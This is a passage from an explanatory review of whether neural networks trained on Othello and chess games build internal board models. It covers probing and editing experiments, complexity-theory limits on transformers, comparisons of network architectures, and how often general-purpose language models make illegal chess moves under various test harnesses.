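| Seventh | 56.8% | +15.8 |
| Eighth | 42.5% | +1.5 |

Editing only the fifth layer worked almost as well as editing several layers, but editing only the eighth and last layer had practically no effect. Someone who tested only the last layer would wrongly conclude that this network does not use its board representation.

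The failure at the last layer also makes the successful edits more convincing. A sceptic might suspect that the probe's direction simply raises or lowers the probability of certain moves, without involving a board. But then it should work at least as well at the last layer, right before the output. The edit seems to need later layers that do something with the changed board. (The very low figures for the first two layers probably mean that a strong edit there disrupts the network, since they are far below the rate without any edit.)

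We can therefore learn little from the gradients about whether the board determines the move. They should be at right angles at the last layer whether or not the middle layers used the board. Even in a middle layer, right angles would be weak evidence, because correcting an error about a rook in the corner may not make the next human move easier to predict. The joint training is also weak evidence, because its probe was attached to the last layer, where a network could learn to encode the board without using it earlier.

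The attack on the board is also hard to interpret, because the board decoded at the end of the network may differ from the one that the middle layers use. In Othello-GPT, the error rate of Li and colleagues' non-linear probe rose from 1.7% in the seventh layer to 4.6% in the eighth, and Karvonen's probes for the smaller chess network were most accurate in the sixth layer. Balogh and Jelasity also labelled pieces as white or black rather than mine or yours, which is harder for a linear probe in Othello. Their separately trained probes got between 82% and 97% of squares right, compared with 99% for Karvonen's. An opponent that looks for positions where the probe is wrong may find the probe's own mistakes, which would not affect the network's moves.

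One of their results still holds. In the jointly trained networks, the last layer encoded the board almost perfectly in ordinary games, and when the attack forced an illegal move, the decoded board usually ruled that move out. The networks therefore made illegal moves even when they contained the information needed to avoid them.

The two sets of experiments are therefore compatible. Karvonen's edits show that changing the decoded board usually changes the move, and Balogh and Jelasity show that a correct decoded board does not guarantee a legal move. Balogh and Jelasity's networks may also depend on the board less than Karvonen's do. Both sets of networks read games from the same collection, but Karvonen's received standard notation, which is harder to follow without a board than the UCI notation the others received. Anyone can test edits to the middle layers of Balogh and Jelasity's networks,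 because the networks and many of the probes are public in a collection called *chess-models* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026).

### Many small rules

Edits show that the board affects the move, but not how the network gets from the board to the move. In 2024, a detailed analysis of Othello-GPT found what it called a "bag of heuristics". The network seemed to work out the board with many separate rules, each concerned with a few squares. A programmer would instead write a short procedure that starts from a square, looks along each of the eight directions, and checks for a row of the opponent's discs with the player's own disc at the end. The analysis could not exclude a more general procedure alongside the separate rules.

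*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* extends this work by automating the search for rules. For each neuron, the researchers trained a decision tree to predict how strongly the neuron responds. The tree asks a sequence of up to four yes-or-no questions about the contents of the squares, the latest move and the discs it flipped. The answers that lead to a strong response can be written out as a rule, like the a4 shortcut described earlier, which the 2024 analysis had found in a second-layer neuron. If a4 was just played and b4 and c4 are occupied, that neuron marks b4, c4 and d4 as belonging to the player who just moved.

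That rule updates the board. Neurons in later layers tend to detect patterns that make a move legal, such as an empty square followed along a diagonal by an opponent's disc and then one of the player's own.

In the sixth of the eight layers, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in the responses of 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%). The others may combine more squares than four questions can cover, or work together in ways that can't be seen in any single neuron. The paper also cites research that found circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next and do not follow this kind of rule.

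A tree can predict a neuron's response without capturing what the neuron does for the network, so the researchers ran two kinds of ablation. In one, they replaced the well-explained neurons with the outputs of their trees, and the network still predicted legal moves accurately. In the other, they removed the same neurons or fixed each at its average response, and accuracy fell sharply, especially for the sixth and seventh layers.

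The other experiment tested individual rules. For each of the 60 playable squares, the researchers chose a pattern of three squares that makes a move there legal and switched off the neurons whose trees respond to it. They then compared positions in which this pattern made the move legal with positions in which a different pattern did. If the rules are right, the network should stop predicting the move mainly in the first kind of position.

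| Effect on the probability of the legal move | Chosen pattern | Different pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Fell below 10% of its original value, all 60 squares | 28.7% | 9.4% |
| Fell below 1% of its original value, all 60 squares | 5.8% | 1.5% |
| Fell below 10%, without the 12 squares around the centre | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Fell below 1%, without the 12 squares around the centre | 7.7% | 0.8% |

The neurons do some of what their rules describe, because the effect is several times as large for the chosen pattern. But even away from the centre, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability in about two-thirds of cases. The network must therefore have other ways of recognising the same pattern, as the researchers also conclude.

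### Can a collection of rules be a world model?

In their paper on the meaning of "world model", Li and colleagues propose a definition with two requirements: a simple probe can recover the state, and the state affects the output. The definition doesn't restrict how the network works out the state, so Othello-GPT's board counts as a world model whether it comes from one general procedure or from many special cases.

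A list of local rules can be exact, although the word "heuristic" suggests a rule of thumb that sometimes fails. A move in Othello is legal if it traps a row of the opponent's discs in at least one direction. There are only 960 such patterns, counting every combination of playable square, direction and row length. A network that checked all of them would identify the legal moves in every position, including new ones, whereas a lookup table of whole games would fail as soon as a game departed from the table. Othello-GPT has about 16,000 neurons, so it has room for such a list. There are few other ways for it to find legal moves, since a transformer with eight layers cannot run a loop that visits one square after another, as a programmer's procedure would.

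The case against calling this a world model is that nothing keeps the separate rules consistent. If a program has a single procedure for trapped discs, a mistake in it will affect the whole board, and training will soon expose it. In a network with hundreds of separate rules, one for a long diagonal near the edge could be missing or wrong while all the others work, and this might rarely matter in ordinary games. The a4 shortcut, for example, is inexact. Balogh and Jelasity cite the 2024 analysis as evidence that Othello-GPT's world model is fragmented. On this stricter view, a world model has to give the right state after every legal sequence, so a collection of rules that are usually right does not qualify.

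The edits help somewhat with the disagreement, which the number of rules cannot settle. Othello-GPT's predictions followed the edited board even when legal play could never have produced it, so its rules for choosing moves must combine correctly well beyond the games it was trained on. That is good evidence of a world model in the first sense, at least for the version trained on random games. It is weaker evidence about the rules that compute the board, because an edit bypasses them by supplying the finished board.

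## Training data, model size and architecture

How well a network works out the board from the moves depends on its design, its size and its training data. More training games helped in every comparison Balogh and Jelasity made of networks under adversarial attack, but no amount of data can help a design that cannot do the computation. This is a concern for transformers, at least with long sequences.

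### A fixed number of steps

The obvious way to track a game is to update the state after each move. This takes 100 steps for 100 moves, and each step depends on the one before. A transformer instead processes all the moves in parallel, one layer at a time, so a 12-layer model has 12 sequential steps whether the game has lasted 10 moves or 200. A wider network does more computation in each step but has no more steps.

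Some tasks have shortcuts. To know whether a light is on after many presses of a switch, it is enough to know whether the number of presses is odd or even, and a network can count them in parallel. Counting fails for five cups in a row and a list of swaps, because the order of the swaps matters. But neighbouring swaps can be combined into one rearrangement, then neighbouring pairs into a longer one:

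a₁a₂a₃a₄ = (a₁a₂)(a₃a₄)

Each round doubles the number of swaps covered, so 100 swaps take 7 rounds and 1,000 take 10. This is far quicker than going one by one, but the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, and the model has a fixed number of layers.

The complexity class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve with a polynomial number of gates, including gates that check whether at least k of their inputs are on. In NC¹, the depth can grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Barrington proved in the 1980s that tracking rearrangements of five objects is NC¹-complete, so if this problem were in TC⁰, every problem in NC¹ would be too. Earlier work had shown that transformers can solve only problems in TC⁰ if their numerical precision grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, as most researchers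 believe, no such transformer with a fixed number of layers can track five objects through arbitrarily long lists of rearrangements.

### Five objects on a chessboard

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, proved that tracking chess games in start-and-end-square notation is at least as hard for a network as tracking rearrangements of five objects. They put a black rook on a8 and black queens on b8, c8, d8 and e8. Any two of these pieces can be swapped by a fixed series of moves. To swap the pieces on a8 and c8, Black plays a8a7, c8c6, a7c7, c6a6, c7c8 and a6a8, while White moves a piece back and forth between a1 and b1. Any list of rearrangements can therefore be rewritten as chess moves, and the final board shows where the rook has ended up.

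The proof depends on a notation in which a8a7 could be a rook's move or a queen's. In standard notation a rook's move begins with R, so the last such move would show where the rook is. Merrill and colleagues therefore note that standard notation may make tracking easier.

The proof also ignores the rules on draws. Each swap takes six moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, so the 75-move rule would end the game after twelve swaps, and repeated positions could end it sooner. Since real chess games have a maximum length, some very deep transformer could in principle track all of them. The theorem describes how the required depth grows with game length, but it doesn't give the length at which a particular network will start to fail.

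A model that writes out its working reads each token it has written, so every new token adds another pass through all the layers. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) points out that results about what transformers can compute depend on whether the model may write these intermediate tokens, as well as on details like numerical precision and the form of attention.

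### The assumption after autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, AI systems settled several famous problems in complexity theory and refuted one widely used hypothesis. None of these results establishes whether TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, so the limit on transformers still depends on an unproved conjecture.

The refuted hypothesis concerned the time needed to solve the logic problem 3-SAT. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes a new algorithm that is faster than the hypothesis allowed but still far too slow to bear on NC¹, whose problems are all easy by comparison. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory. The class involved contains both TC⁰ and NC¹, but the result does not settle whether those two are equal. The November proof of VP ≠ VNP, explained in Aaronson's *I've been drinking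 wine in my kitchen* (2026), is about circuits that add and multiply.

No title among the theoretical results in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) concerns TC⁰ and NC¹ either. P versus NP was still open on 3 December, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), but proving that P and NP differ would not settle whether TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, because TC⁰ and NC¹ both lie inside P.

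If the two classes turned out to be equal, the theorem would no longer rule out a transformer that tracks chess games of any length. Such a transformer might still not exist, since transformers may be able to solve only some of the problems in TC⁰.

### Networks that update a state

A recurrent network seems better suited to the task. It keeps a vector h and updates it after every token x, so it gets one more sequential step with each move. In the simplest recent designs the update is

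hᵢ = Aᵢhᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢxᵢ

where Aᵢ and Bᵢ are matrices. The main result of Merrill and colleagues is that many of these networks are no better off than transformers. In Mamba, for example, Aᵢ is diagonal, which means that it multiplies each number in h by a separate factor and never mixes one number with another. The combined effect of many updates is then just a product of factors, and a constant-depth circuit can compute that. If Aᵢ is a full matrix that depends on the current token, it can move the contents of one entry to another, as a swap does. One layer of this kind can track five objects for any length of time.

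Merrill and colleagues also trained networks on three tasks with 60 possible states each, and looked for the smallest number of layers that gave more than 90% accuracy at each sequence length. A traditional recurrent network and a network with full matrices needed only one layer at every length tested. In the two tasks where the order of the updates matters, transformers and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew.

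However, one of those two tasks is known to lie in TC⁰, so the theorem does not explain why the networks needed more layers for it. Either transformers cannot use the known shortcut or training does not find it. Similarly, a transformer that loses track of a game may be deep enough for the task but not have learned to do it.

### Two ways of tracking rearrangements

To study what transformers learn, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025, *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*) generated a million sequences, each consisting of 100 rearrangements of either three or five objects. They used 90% of the sequences to train language models to output the arrangement after every step. Most of the models were copies of Pythia-160M, which had already been trained on ordinary text.

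The researchers predicted what they would observe if the model used each of several possible methods. If it applied the rearrangements one at a time, one per layer, a probe on the tenth layer could decode only about the first ten arrangements. If it combined neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, the number of decodable arrangements would double with each layer. They checked these predictions with probes and with *activation patching*, which involves running the model on two sequences that differ only in the first rearrangement, copying activations from one run into the other, and observing which copies change the answer.

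The researchers found no sign that any model worked step by step. Some models used what the researchers call the *associative algorithm*, combining neighbouring groups so that each layer covered about twice as many rearrangements as the last. Others used the *parity-associative algorithm*. Their early layers computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible arrangements (60 of the 120 for five objects). These models then found the right arrangement among the rest by combining groups.

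Both kinds of model were almost perfect up to roughly the length of their training sequences, and then accuracy fell sharply. Models with the associative algorithm generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than the others. Beyond a certain length, the models with the shortcut still got odd or even right but picked the wrong arrangement, a failure that a test of odd or even alone would have missed.

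Model size had little effect on which algorithm a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative algorithm and the parity version. Pythia models mostly learned the associative algorithm if they had already been trained on text, and the parity version if they started from random weights. The order of the training examples could change which one a model learned. Li, Guo and Andreas could also influence the result by training models on another task first. Models first trained to predict odd or even learned the parity version, while untrained models that first learned to continue artificial documents with recurring topics always learned the associative one. Training data can therefore affect a network's method as well as its accuracy.

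The associative algorithm would suit chess in UCI notation, where most moves just carry the contents of one square to another. A series of such moves can be summed up by listing, for each square, where its contents were at the start. Othello has no such simple summary, because the discs that a move flips depend on the colours of other discs. It is unknown whether game-playing networks use the associative algorithm. Li, Guo and Andreas leave open whether models use these algorithms for anything besides rearrangements.

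### Ten million chess games

*Chess-World-Model* compares network designs on real games. Walker and Lyons trained networks on 10 million Lichess games in UCI notation, with one token per move. After every move, the network has to output all 75 labels of the state. The scores below are exact state accuracy, which counts a state as correct only if every label is right.

Walker and Lyons compared a transformer with three recurrent designs (SLiCE, Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet) whose state updates can do more than scale each number separately. Each design came in four sizes, from one layer and about 3 million parameters to six layers and 35 to 43 million. To give each design a fair chance, they first trained 1,728 combinations of design, size and training settings for one pass through the data, then retrained the best from scratch for four passes.

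Walker and Lyons used three test sets of 10,000 games each. The first contained human games from a later month than the training games. In the second, both sides chose legal moves at random until the game ended. These random games averaged 328 moves, counting both sides, compared with 69 for the human games, so a network might fail on them because of their length or their strange positions. To separate these two possible causes, Walker and Lyons made the third set by cutting the random games to the lengths of the human ones.

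| Design | Human games, about 8M parameters | Human games, largest size | Random games of equal length, about 8M | Random games of equal length, largest size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 74.44% | 99.96% | 39.10% | 97.38% |
| SLiCE | 96.57% | 99.95% | 74.65% | 96.60% |
| Mamba-3 | 98.13% | 99.99% | 81.62% | 99.03% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 99.12% | 99.96% | 88.43% | 98.71% |

At 8 million parameters, the recurrent designs are far ahead of the transformer, as expected from the theory. At the largest size, the transformer has caught up on human games and overtaken SLiCE on random ones. A design's theoretical power is a poor guide to its rank once the networks are large enough for games of this length. Each increase in size added both layers and width, so the results cannot show whether the transformer improved because it had more sequential steps or more parameters.

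Walker and Lyons tested the theory more directly by weakening the recurrent designs. Making SLiCE's matrices diagonal lowered its score on random games of equal length by 5 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model's size. The change also makes the model smaller, but that does not account for the drop, because a diagonal version with 27 million parameters scored 91.26%, while an ordinary SLiCE with 19 million scored 94.40%. Replacing Mamba-3 with the less expressive Mamba-2 lowered the score by 3 to 13 points.

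The cleanest comparison is between two versions of Gated DeltaNet with the same number of parameters. One version allows the update matrix to have negative eigenvalues, so it can reverse the sign of some combination of the numbers in h. An exact swap requires this, because exchanging x and y leaves x + y unchanged but reverses the sign of x − y. Allowing negative eigenvalues added 8 points at 8 million parameters and 2 points at the next size. At the largest size, the version without them was ahead by 0.15 points. Greater expressive power helps small networks most, and larger ones seem to reach the same answers in other ways.

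### When random games run to their natural end

The ranking changes again on the full-length random games, where Gated DeltaNet scores lowest of the four at 61.19%, down from 98.71% on the shortened games.

| Largest networks, full-length random games | All 75 labels | Board only | Both move counters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 72.93% | 81.25% | 84.85% |
| SLiCE | 73.46% | 84.97% | 84.77% |
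| Mamba-3 | 81.13% | 92.08% | 86.99% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 61.19% | 87.44% | 65.92% |

Most of Gated DeltaNet's extra errors are in the counters, and it ranks second when only the board is scored. The network outputs each counter as two bytes and treats each byte value as a separate class, so in long games it has to produce values that are rare or absent in human games. Gated DeltaNet got 86.80% of states right after 160 to 180 moves but only 13.23% after 240 to 260, although on average just one of the 75 labels was wrong by then.

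The 61.19% greatly overstates how often this network would misjudge legality, because the counters do not affect whether a particular move is legal. But all four networks also misplaced pieces in long random games, getting the board wrong in 8 to 19% of positions, depending on the design. Every design scored 0.00% on the whole state between moves 500 and 520, with an average of two to five wrong labels per position.

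### Why familiar games hide failures

As the networks grow, their scores on human games become nearly identical while they still make mistakes on random games. At about 18 million parameters, the four designs scored between 99.85 and 99.94% on human games, but between 92.51 and 98.06% on random games of equal length. The next increase in size raised the transformer's score by 0.10 points on human games and 4.87 points on random ones.

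Human games cover only a small part of legal chess, and a rough rule can be nearly perfect within that part. For example, the move e1g1 is usually castling. A network could learn to move a rook from h1 to f1 whenever it reads e1g1, without checking that the piece on e1 is a king. It would be right in most human games, and wrong whenever a queen or rook makes that move. A larger network can store more such rules and more exceptions to them. It may also learn the general rule, but its score on human games would be almost the same either way.

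Memorised positions explain little of the high scores. About 17% of the move sequences in the test set of human games also occur in the training games, as do 23% of the positions, ignoring the counters. When Walker and Lyons excluded either the repeated sequences or the repeated positions, the largest networks still got 99.93 to 99.98% of states right. The errors on random games come from unusual combinations of moves rather than unfamiliar tokens, since all 1,968 different moves in the full-length random games also occur in the training data.

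Increasing the transformer's size improved its accuracy, and its error rate on random games of equal length fell from 7.49% to 2.62% between the two largest sizes. But its error rate on human games was 0.04%, about one sixty-fifth of the 2.62% rate on random games. The gap was wider over whole games. The transformer tracked 99.61% of human games without a mistake, compared with 76.62% of random ones.

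### What small networks leave open

These figures may not predict how large language models would perform, because those models learn from the text of game records, without the correct state as a target. High scores in *Chess-World-Model* show what a design can learn with that direct help, which may be much more than it would learn from text. The failures are more informative because they occurred despite the help.

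General-purpose models also have far more parameters than the networks in *Chess-World-Model*, and usually many more layers. If each layer can double the length of the sequence that a network handles, as in the associative algorithm, a few extra layers make a large difference, and the longest sequence that a general-purpose model can handle in theory may be much longer than any chess game. Such a model may play illegal moves because it has had too little practice, even though its architecture could handle the task. A reasoning model can also write down the board as it goes, which none of the networks in *Chess-World-Model* could do.

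The ranking of the designs is uncertain even for small networks. Each score comes from a single trained network, and the confidence intervals account only for the choice of test games. Li, Guo and Andreas found that two training runs that differed only in the order of the data could produce different algorithms. A gap such as the 0.78 points between SLiCE and the transformer on random games might disappear or reverse if both were retrained.

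## How often general-purpose models break the rules

General-purpose models make illegal moves in chess at rates ranging from almost zero to over 90%. Much of this variation comes from the harness and the choice of positions.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3.5

In 2020, *The Chess Transformer* fine-tuned GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, on chess games. Kolasani and colleagues credit this and similar studies with improving move legality and opening play, but note that the studies tested models offline or one turn at a time.

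In 2023, Nicholas Carlini found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct could play mostly legal chess without special training. He gave it the start of a game in PGN, the standard format for game records, and the model continued the text. Chat models from the same period did much worse. In LLM CHESS, four chat versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo each lost all 30 of their games by failing to give usable answers. Pleiss and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the board in FEN and found that 62.8% of its UCI moves were illegal even in common opening positions. These tests used very different prompts from Carlini's, so it is unclear from these results how much of the difference comes from the model itself.

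One proposed explanation is that a PGN record looks like the chess in a model's training text, while a chat prompt does not. A result for the later chat model GPT-4.1 gives this some support. When Liu and colleagues gave it the board but no list of legal moves, 68.4% of its moves were legal. This rose to 70.2% when they added the recent moves in UCI notation and to 75.4% when they added them in PGN, but a gain of seven points is far too small to explain the whole gap.

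Other explanations are that training for conversation weakens a model's ability to continue a game record, or that OpenAI included unusually many good chess games in this model's training data. Liu and colleagues say that deeper analysis revealed a reliance on memorised patterns. Memorised games alone are an unlikely explanation, since most games soon diverge from any recorded game, as Karvonen found with small networks, but memorised patterns of play are harder to rule out.

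### LLM CHESS

LLM CHESS appeared in December 2025, but the newest models it tested date from about April of that year. Each model played Black in 30 or more games against an opponent that moved at random, and the model could retrieve the board and a list of legal moves. Kolasani and colleagues call a loss an instruction-following error if the model used up its attempts or turns.

According to the paper, such errors ended 71.9% of games for non-reasoning models and 24.4% for reasoning models. It describes these figures as averages over the 44 models that scored above zero, but the averages for those models in its full results are only about 41% and 9%. Adding 35 models that lost every game through such errors, and counting three of them as reasoning models, reproduces the published averages almost exactly. Many of the 35 were small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The gap between 71.9% and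 24.4% therefore partly reflects which models Kolasani and colleagues chose to test.

Instruction-following errors ended fewer than 4% of games for ten of the 29 non-reasoning models that scored above zero, including GPT-4, GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These ten could follow the protocol but not win, and at least 80% of their games were drawn at the limit of 100 moves per side.

Kolasani and colleagues analysed the instruction-following errors of 76 models and found an average of 74.9 illegal moves per 1,000 moves, or about one in every 13. For every 1,000 moves there were also 122.7 unusable actions, which are answers in which the harness can't find any of the three permitted commands. Unusable actions made up 62.1% of all mistakes and illegal moves the other 37.9%. The models could ask for a list of legal moves, but in some conversations a model requested the list and then chose a move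 that was not on it.

These averages say little about the strongest models. OpenAI's o3, at medium reasoning effort, won all 48 of its games.

Kolasani and colleagues conclude that most failures come from models that cannot call the right command. The mistakes per move support this, but the reasons games stopped are less clear. Of the abnormal endings, 64.8% came from "too many wrong actions", a category that includes both illegal moves and unreadable answers. Another 14.0% came from reaching the turn limit, and the remaining 21.3% from technical errors such as timeouts.

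A model can understand chess fairly well and still fail the protocol, as a further experiment shows. DeepSeek-R1 alone completed 62.4% of its games and scored 32.3%, where 50% means as many wins as losses. Kolasani and colleagues then had R1 and two copies of GPT-4.1 Mini propose answers, and a GPT-4.1 model combined them into one. This group completed every game and scored 62.9%. Neither GPT-4.1 nor GPT-4.1 Mini scored above 44% alone, so R1 probably contributed much of the chess skill, while the other models probably put the answers in a usable format.

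### Forfeits in tournaments

In August 2025, the data-science platform Kaggle launched a chess competition between eight language models. A model forfeited the game if it failed to produce a legal move in four attempts, so forfeits are a poor measure of how often first attempts were illegal.

ChessArena includes more detailed records. Liu and colleagues published it at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026, but the models are from 2025. The models played over 800 games against one another, a random player and a chess engine trained to imitate amateurs. In a separate test, each model chose a move in each of 1,000 positions taken from these games.

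The models in the table received recent moves and the board in FEN, but no list of legal moves. The last column leaves out unreadable answers.

| Model | Single positions: legal | Full games: unreadable answers | Full games: illegal moves | Full games: legal share of readable moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98.0% | 51.1% | 1.6% | 96.7% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | 90.7% | 16.9% | 8.7% | 89.5% |
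| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5% | 38.5% | 9.2% | 85.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.6% | 9.8% | 18.4% | 79.6% |

o3's readable moves were almost always legal, but counting every failed answer as an illegal move would make it appear to break the rules more than half the time in full games. For all three reasoning models (the first three rows), the last column is close to the first, so unreadable answers explain nearly all of the difference between the two tests. Liu and colleagues attribute such answers to poor instruction following. Their limit of 16,384 tokens per answer may also have cut off some long chains of reasoning.

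Forfeits decided many of the games, and a rating based on such games mostly measures which player forfeits first. The random player won 91 games, 87 of them because its opponent forfeited. DeepSeek-V3 played 48 games without a list of legal moves, and each ended with one player forfeiting. When GPT-4.1 played without the list, forfeits decided 87 of its 105 decisive games.

Illegal moves in ChessArena became rarer as games went on. Across all models and conditions, they made up 5.4% of answers in the first 40 moves, 3.2% in the next 40 and less than 2% after that. By contrast, the small networks in the earlier studies made mistakes more often in very long games. Most of the ChessArena players received the current board and a list of legal moves, so a long history made their task no harder. Liu and colleagues suggest that endgames are simpler because fewer pieces remain. The models that made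 the most mistakes also forfeited early, which left better ones to play the later moves.

### Familiar and unfamiliar positions

Pleiss and colleagues compared successive models on the same positions, 500 of each kind. They collected answers from OpenAI's models in September and October 2025, and from Gemini and Claude in March 2026. Each model received the board in FEN and had to answer with one move, with no retries and no list of legal moves. The table gives the share of answers without a legal move. The figures for the OpenAI models are for moves in UCI notation, and those for Gemini and Claude are for moves in standard notation.

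| Model and reasoning setting | Common openings | After ten random moves by each side | Pieces on random squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, lowest | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking off | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

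Every model that gave illegal answers gave more of them in less familiar positions, apart from the tie at zero for GPT-5 at moderate effort. Pleiss and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the models fail to apply the rules generally. They argue that because the rules are the same in every position, a player who knows them might slow down on a strange board but should not make more illegal moves. They cite an experiment in which novice and expert chess players looked for double checks. Unfamiliar drawings of the pieces slowed both groups, but their error rates stayed below 1%.

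That experiment used a simplified task, and nobody has tested people on the positions in this study. The random boards also differ from the others in how often the player to move is in check, not just in familiarity. This happens on more than half of the random boards, and it rules out most moves that would otherwise be legal. At moderate effort, almost all of GPT-5's remaining errors on these boards occurred when the player was in check. It made illegal moves in 21.9% of the random positions with a check and 0.9% of those without one.

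When Pleiss and colleagues left out positions with a check, GPT-4o's illegal-move rate in standard notation still rose from 32.7% in positions reached by random moves to 51.7% on random boards, so check doesn't explain the whole pattern. The unusual FEN strings may be part of the cause, because a tokeniser can split them into unfamiliar tokens. A model might then misread the board even if it could apply the rules to a board it had read correctly.

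The study also reports that progress is slowing, at least when models use little or no reasoning. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5 at minimal effort, the illegal-move rate fell from 14.4% to 3.0% in common openings but only from 67.6% to 65.0% on random boards. At moderate effort, GPT-5's rate on random boards fell to 12.4%. Testing at minimal effort is a sensible way to isolate improvements other than reasoning, but it understates what GPT-5 can do. The figures for Gemini and Claude also come from their lowest reasoning settings, and Claude's 72.0% includes answers that the length limit cut off.

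### Larger models and smaller ones

Larger models usually break fewer rules than smaller ones from the same family. In ChessArena, without a list of legal moves, Qwen3-8B chose a legal move in 9.8% of single positions. Qwen3-235B, which has almost 30 times as many parameters, did so in 64.2%.

LLM CHESS shows a similar pattern, although OpenAI does not disclose the size of its models. Instruction-following errors ended 1.2% of games for GPT-4.1, 29.8% for GPT-4.1 Mini and all games for GPT-4.1 Nano. The harness offered a list of legal moves, so the differences partly reflect how well each model followed the protocol.

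Larger and newer models are not always more reliable. Such errors ended 95.7% of the 70 games played by DeepSeek-V3, a very large model. The rate was 46.7% for Llama-3-70B and 80.9% for the later Llama-3.3-70B, though with only 30 and 42 games. A model may represent the rules of chess well and still fail because it writes a long answer when the harness expects a command.

### Models that reason before they move

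Comparing the same model, or two closely related ones, with more and less reasoning is a better test than comparing all reasoning models with all other models, because those groups also differ in size, age and quality of training. LLM CHESS includes several such comparisons. Instruction-following errors ended no games for o1, o3, o4-mini and Grok 3 Mini at any level of effort tested, so those models show no difference. The table gives three pairs that do show a difference.

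| Model | Games | Ended by instruction-following errors |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low effort | 56 | 28.6% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 44 | 2.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42 | 11.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 37 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 | 95.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31 | 58.1% |

The first comparison is the best controlled because only the reasoning effort differs. o3-mini used about 2,300 tokens per move at medium effort, compared with 670 at low effort. The Claude comparison shows the same pattern but is based on five failed games. DeepSeek built R1 and V3 from the same base model but trained them differently afterwards, so additional reasoning may not be the only cause of the difference between them. In another pair, the reasoning model did worse, with such errors ending 55.2% of games for Gemini 2.0 Flash and all 30 games for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking.

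GPT-5 gives the best evidence about illegal moves themselves, because Pleiss and colleagues tested it on the same positions with the same prompt at both levels of effort. Raising the effort to moderate removed about four-fifths of the illegal moves on random boards. But the model averaged about 17,000 tokens per random position, compared with 3,400 for common openings, and still failed in one in eight random positions.

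Letting an ordinary chat model write out its thoughts has much less effect. Liu and colleagues tested four non-reasoning models on the same positions in two modes, both without a list of legal moves. The models had to move immediately in one mode and could reason first in the other.

| Model | Legal moves, immediate answer | Legal moves, reasoning allowed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74.0% | 71.6% |
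| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.2% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.1% | 64.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 56.3% | 63.7% |

Three of the four models made slightly fewer legal moves when they could reason first. The difference for GPT-4.1 is small enough to be chance, but with 1,000 positions, the difference for Claude probably isn't. Reasoning seems to prevent illegal moves mainly in models trained to reason. A chat model's explanation may contain mistakes about the board that affect which move it chooses, or it may just justify a move the model would have made anyway.

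### Models trained on chess

A small model can make far fewer illegal moves after training on chess. Liu and colleagues first trained Qwen3-8B on conversations about chess and selected answers from ChessArena games, which raised its share of legal moves in single positions from 9.8% to 66.3%. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for moves that the chess engine Stockfish judged to be good. This raised the share to 87.6%, compared with 71.6% for GPT-4.1, a much stronger general-purpose model. The same training raised another 8-billion-parameter model, Seed-Coder, from 4.5% to 85.1%.

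In full games without a list of legal moves, only 69.3% of the answers from the chess-trained Qwen model were legal. All 16 games ended in a forfeit. The single positions and part of the training data both came from ChessArena games, so those positions may have resembled the training examples more closely than positions in the model's own games did. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model still relies partly on memorisation.

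In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) examined how far such improvements depend on the training positions and the wording of the prompt. Tang tested several models on 600 positions from puzzles in which one side can force checkmate within three moves. Each model received the position in FEN, and in a second version the prompt also stated how many moves the player needed to force checkmate.

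Two of the models, OpenLLaMA and RedPajama, are general-purpose models with 3 billion parameters. Two versions of ChessGPT are based on RedPajama, with further training on chess games, puzzles and websites. Tang also trained three versions of KinGPT, a network with 25 million parameters that learned only the best move in each training position.

| Model | Legal moves, ordinary prompt | Legal moves, prompt with distance to checkmate |
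|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 5.5% | 20.0% |
| RedPajama 3B | 19.3% | 3.1% |
| ChessGPT-Base | 83.7% | 81.0% |
| ChessGPT-Chat | 76.3% | 66.3% |
| KinGPT, trained on puzzles | 98.5% | – |
| KinGPT, trained on engine games | 28.3% | – |
| KinGPT, trained on both | 99.5% | – |

The added sentence is true and doesn't affect which moves are legal, but it almost quadrupled one general model's score and cut the other's to less than a sixth. ChessGPT-Chat's score fell by ten points. A score from a single prompt can therefore be a poor guide to how well a model has learned the rules, especially one with little chess training.

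The KinGPT results show how much the training positions matter. The version trained on puzzles made more legal moves than ChessGPT-Base, which has about 120 times as many parameters, while the version trained on engine games usually failed. Tang concludes that the kind of position in the training data is a dominant factor, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the kind of position from that of the number of different ones. The puzzle version trained on 13.3 million positions and the engine-game version on fewer than 55,000. Training repeated the smaller set thousands of times, so that network may have memorised its examples.

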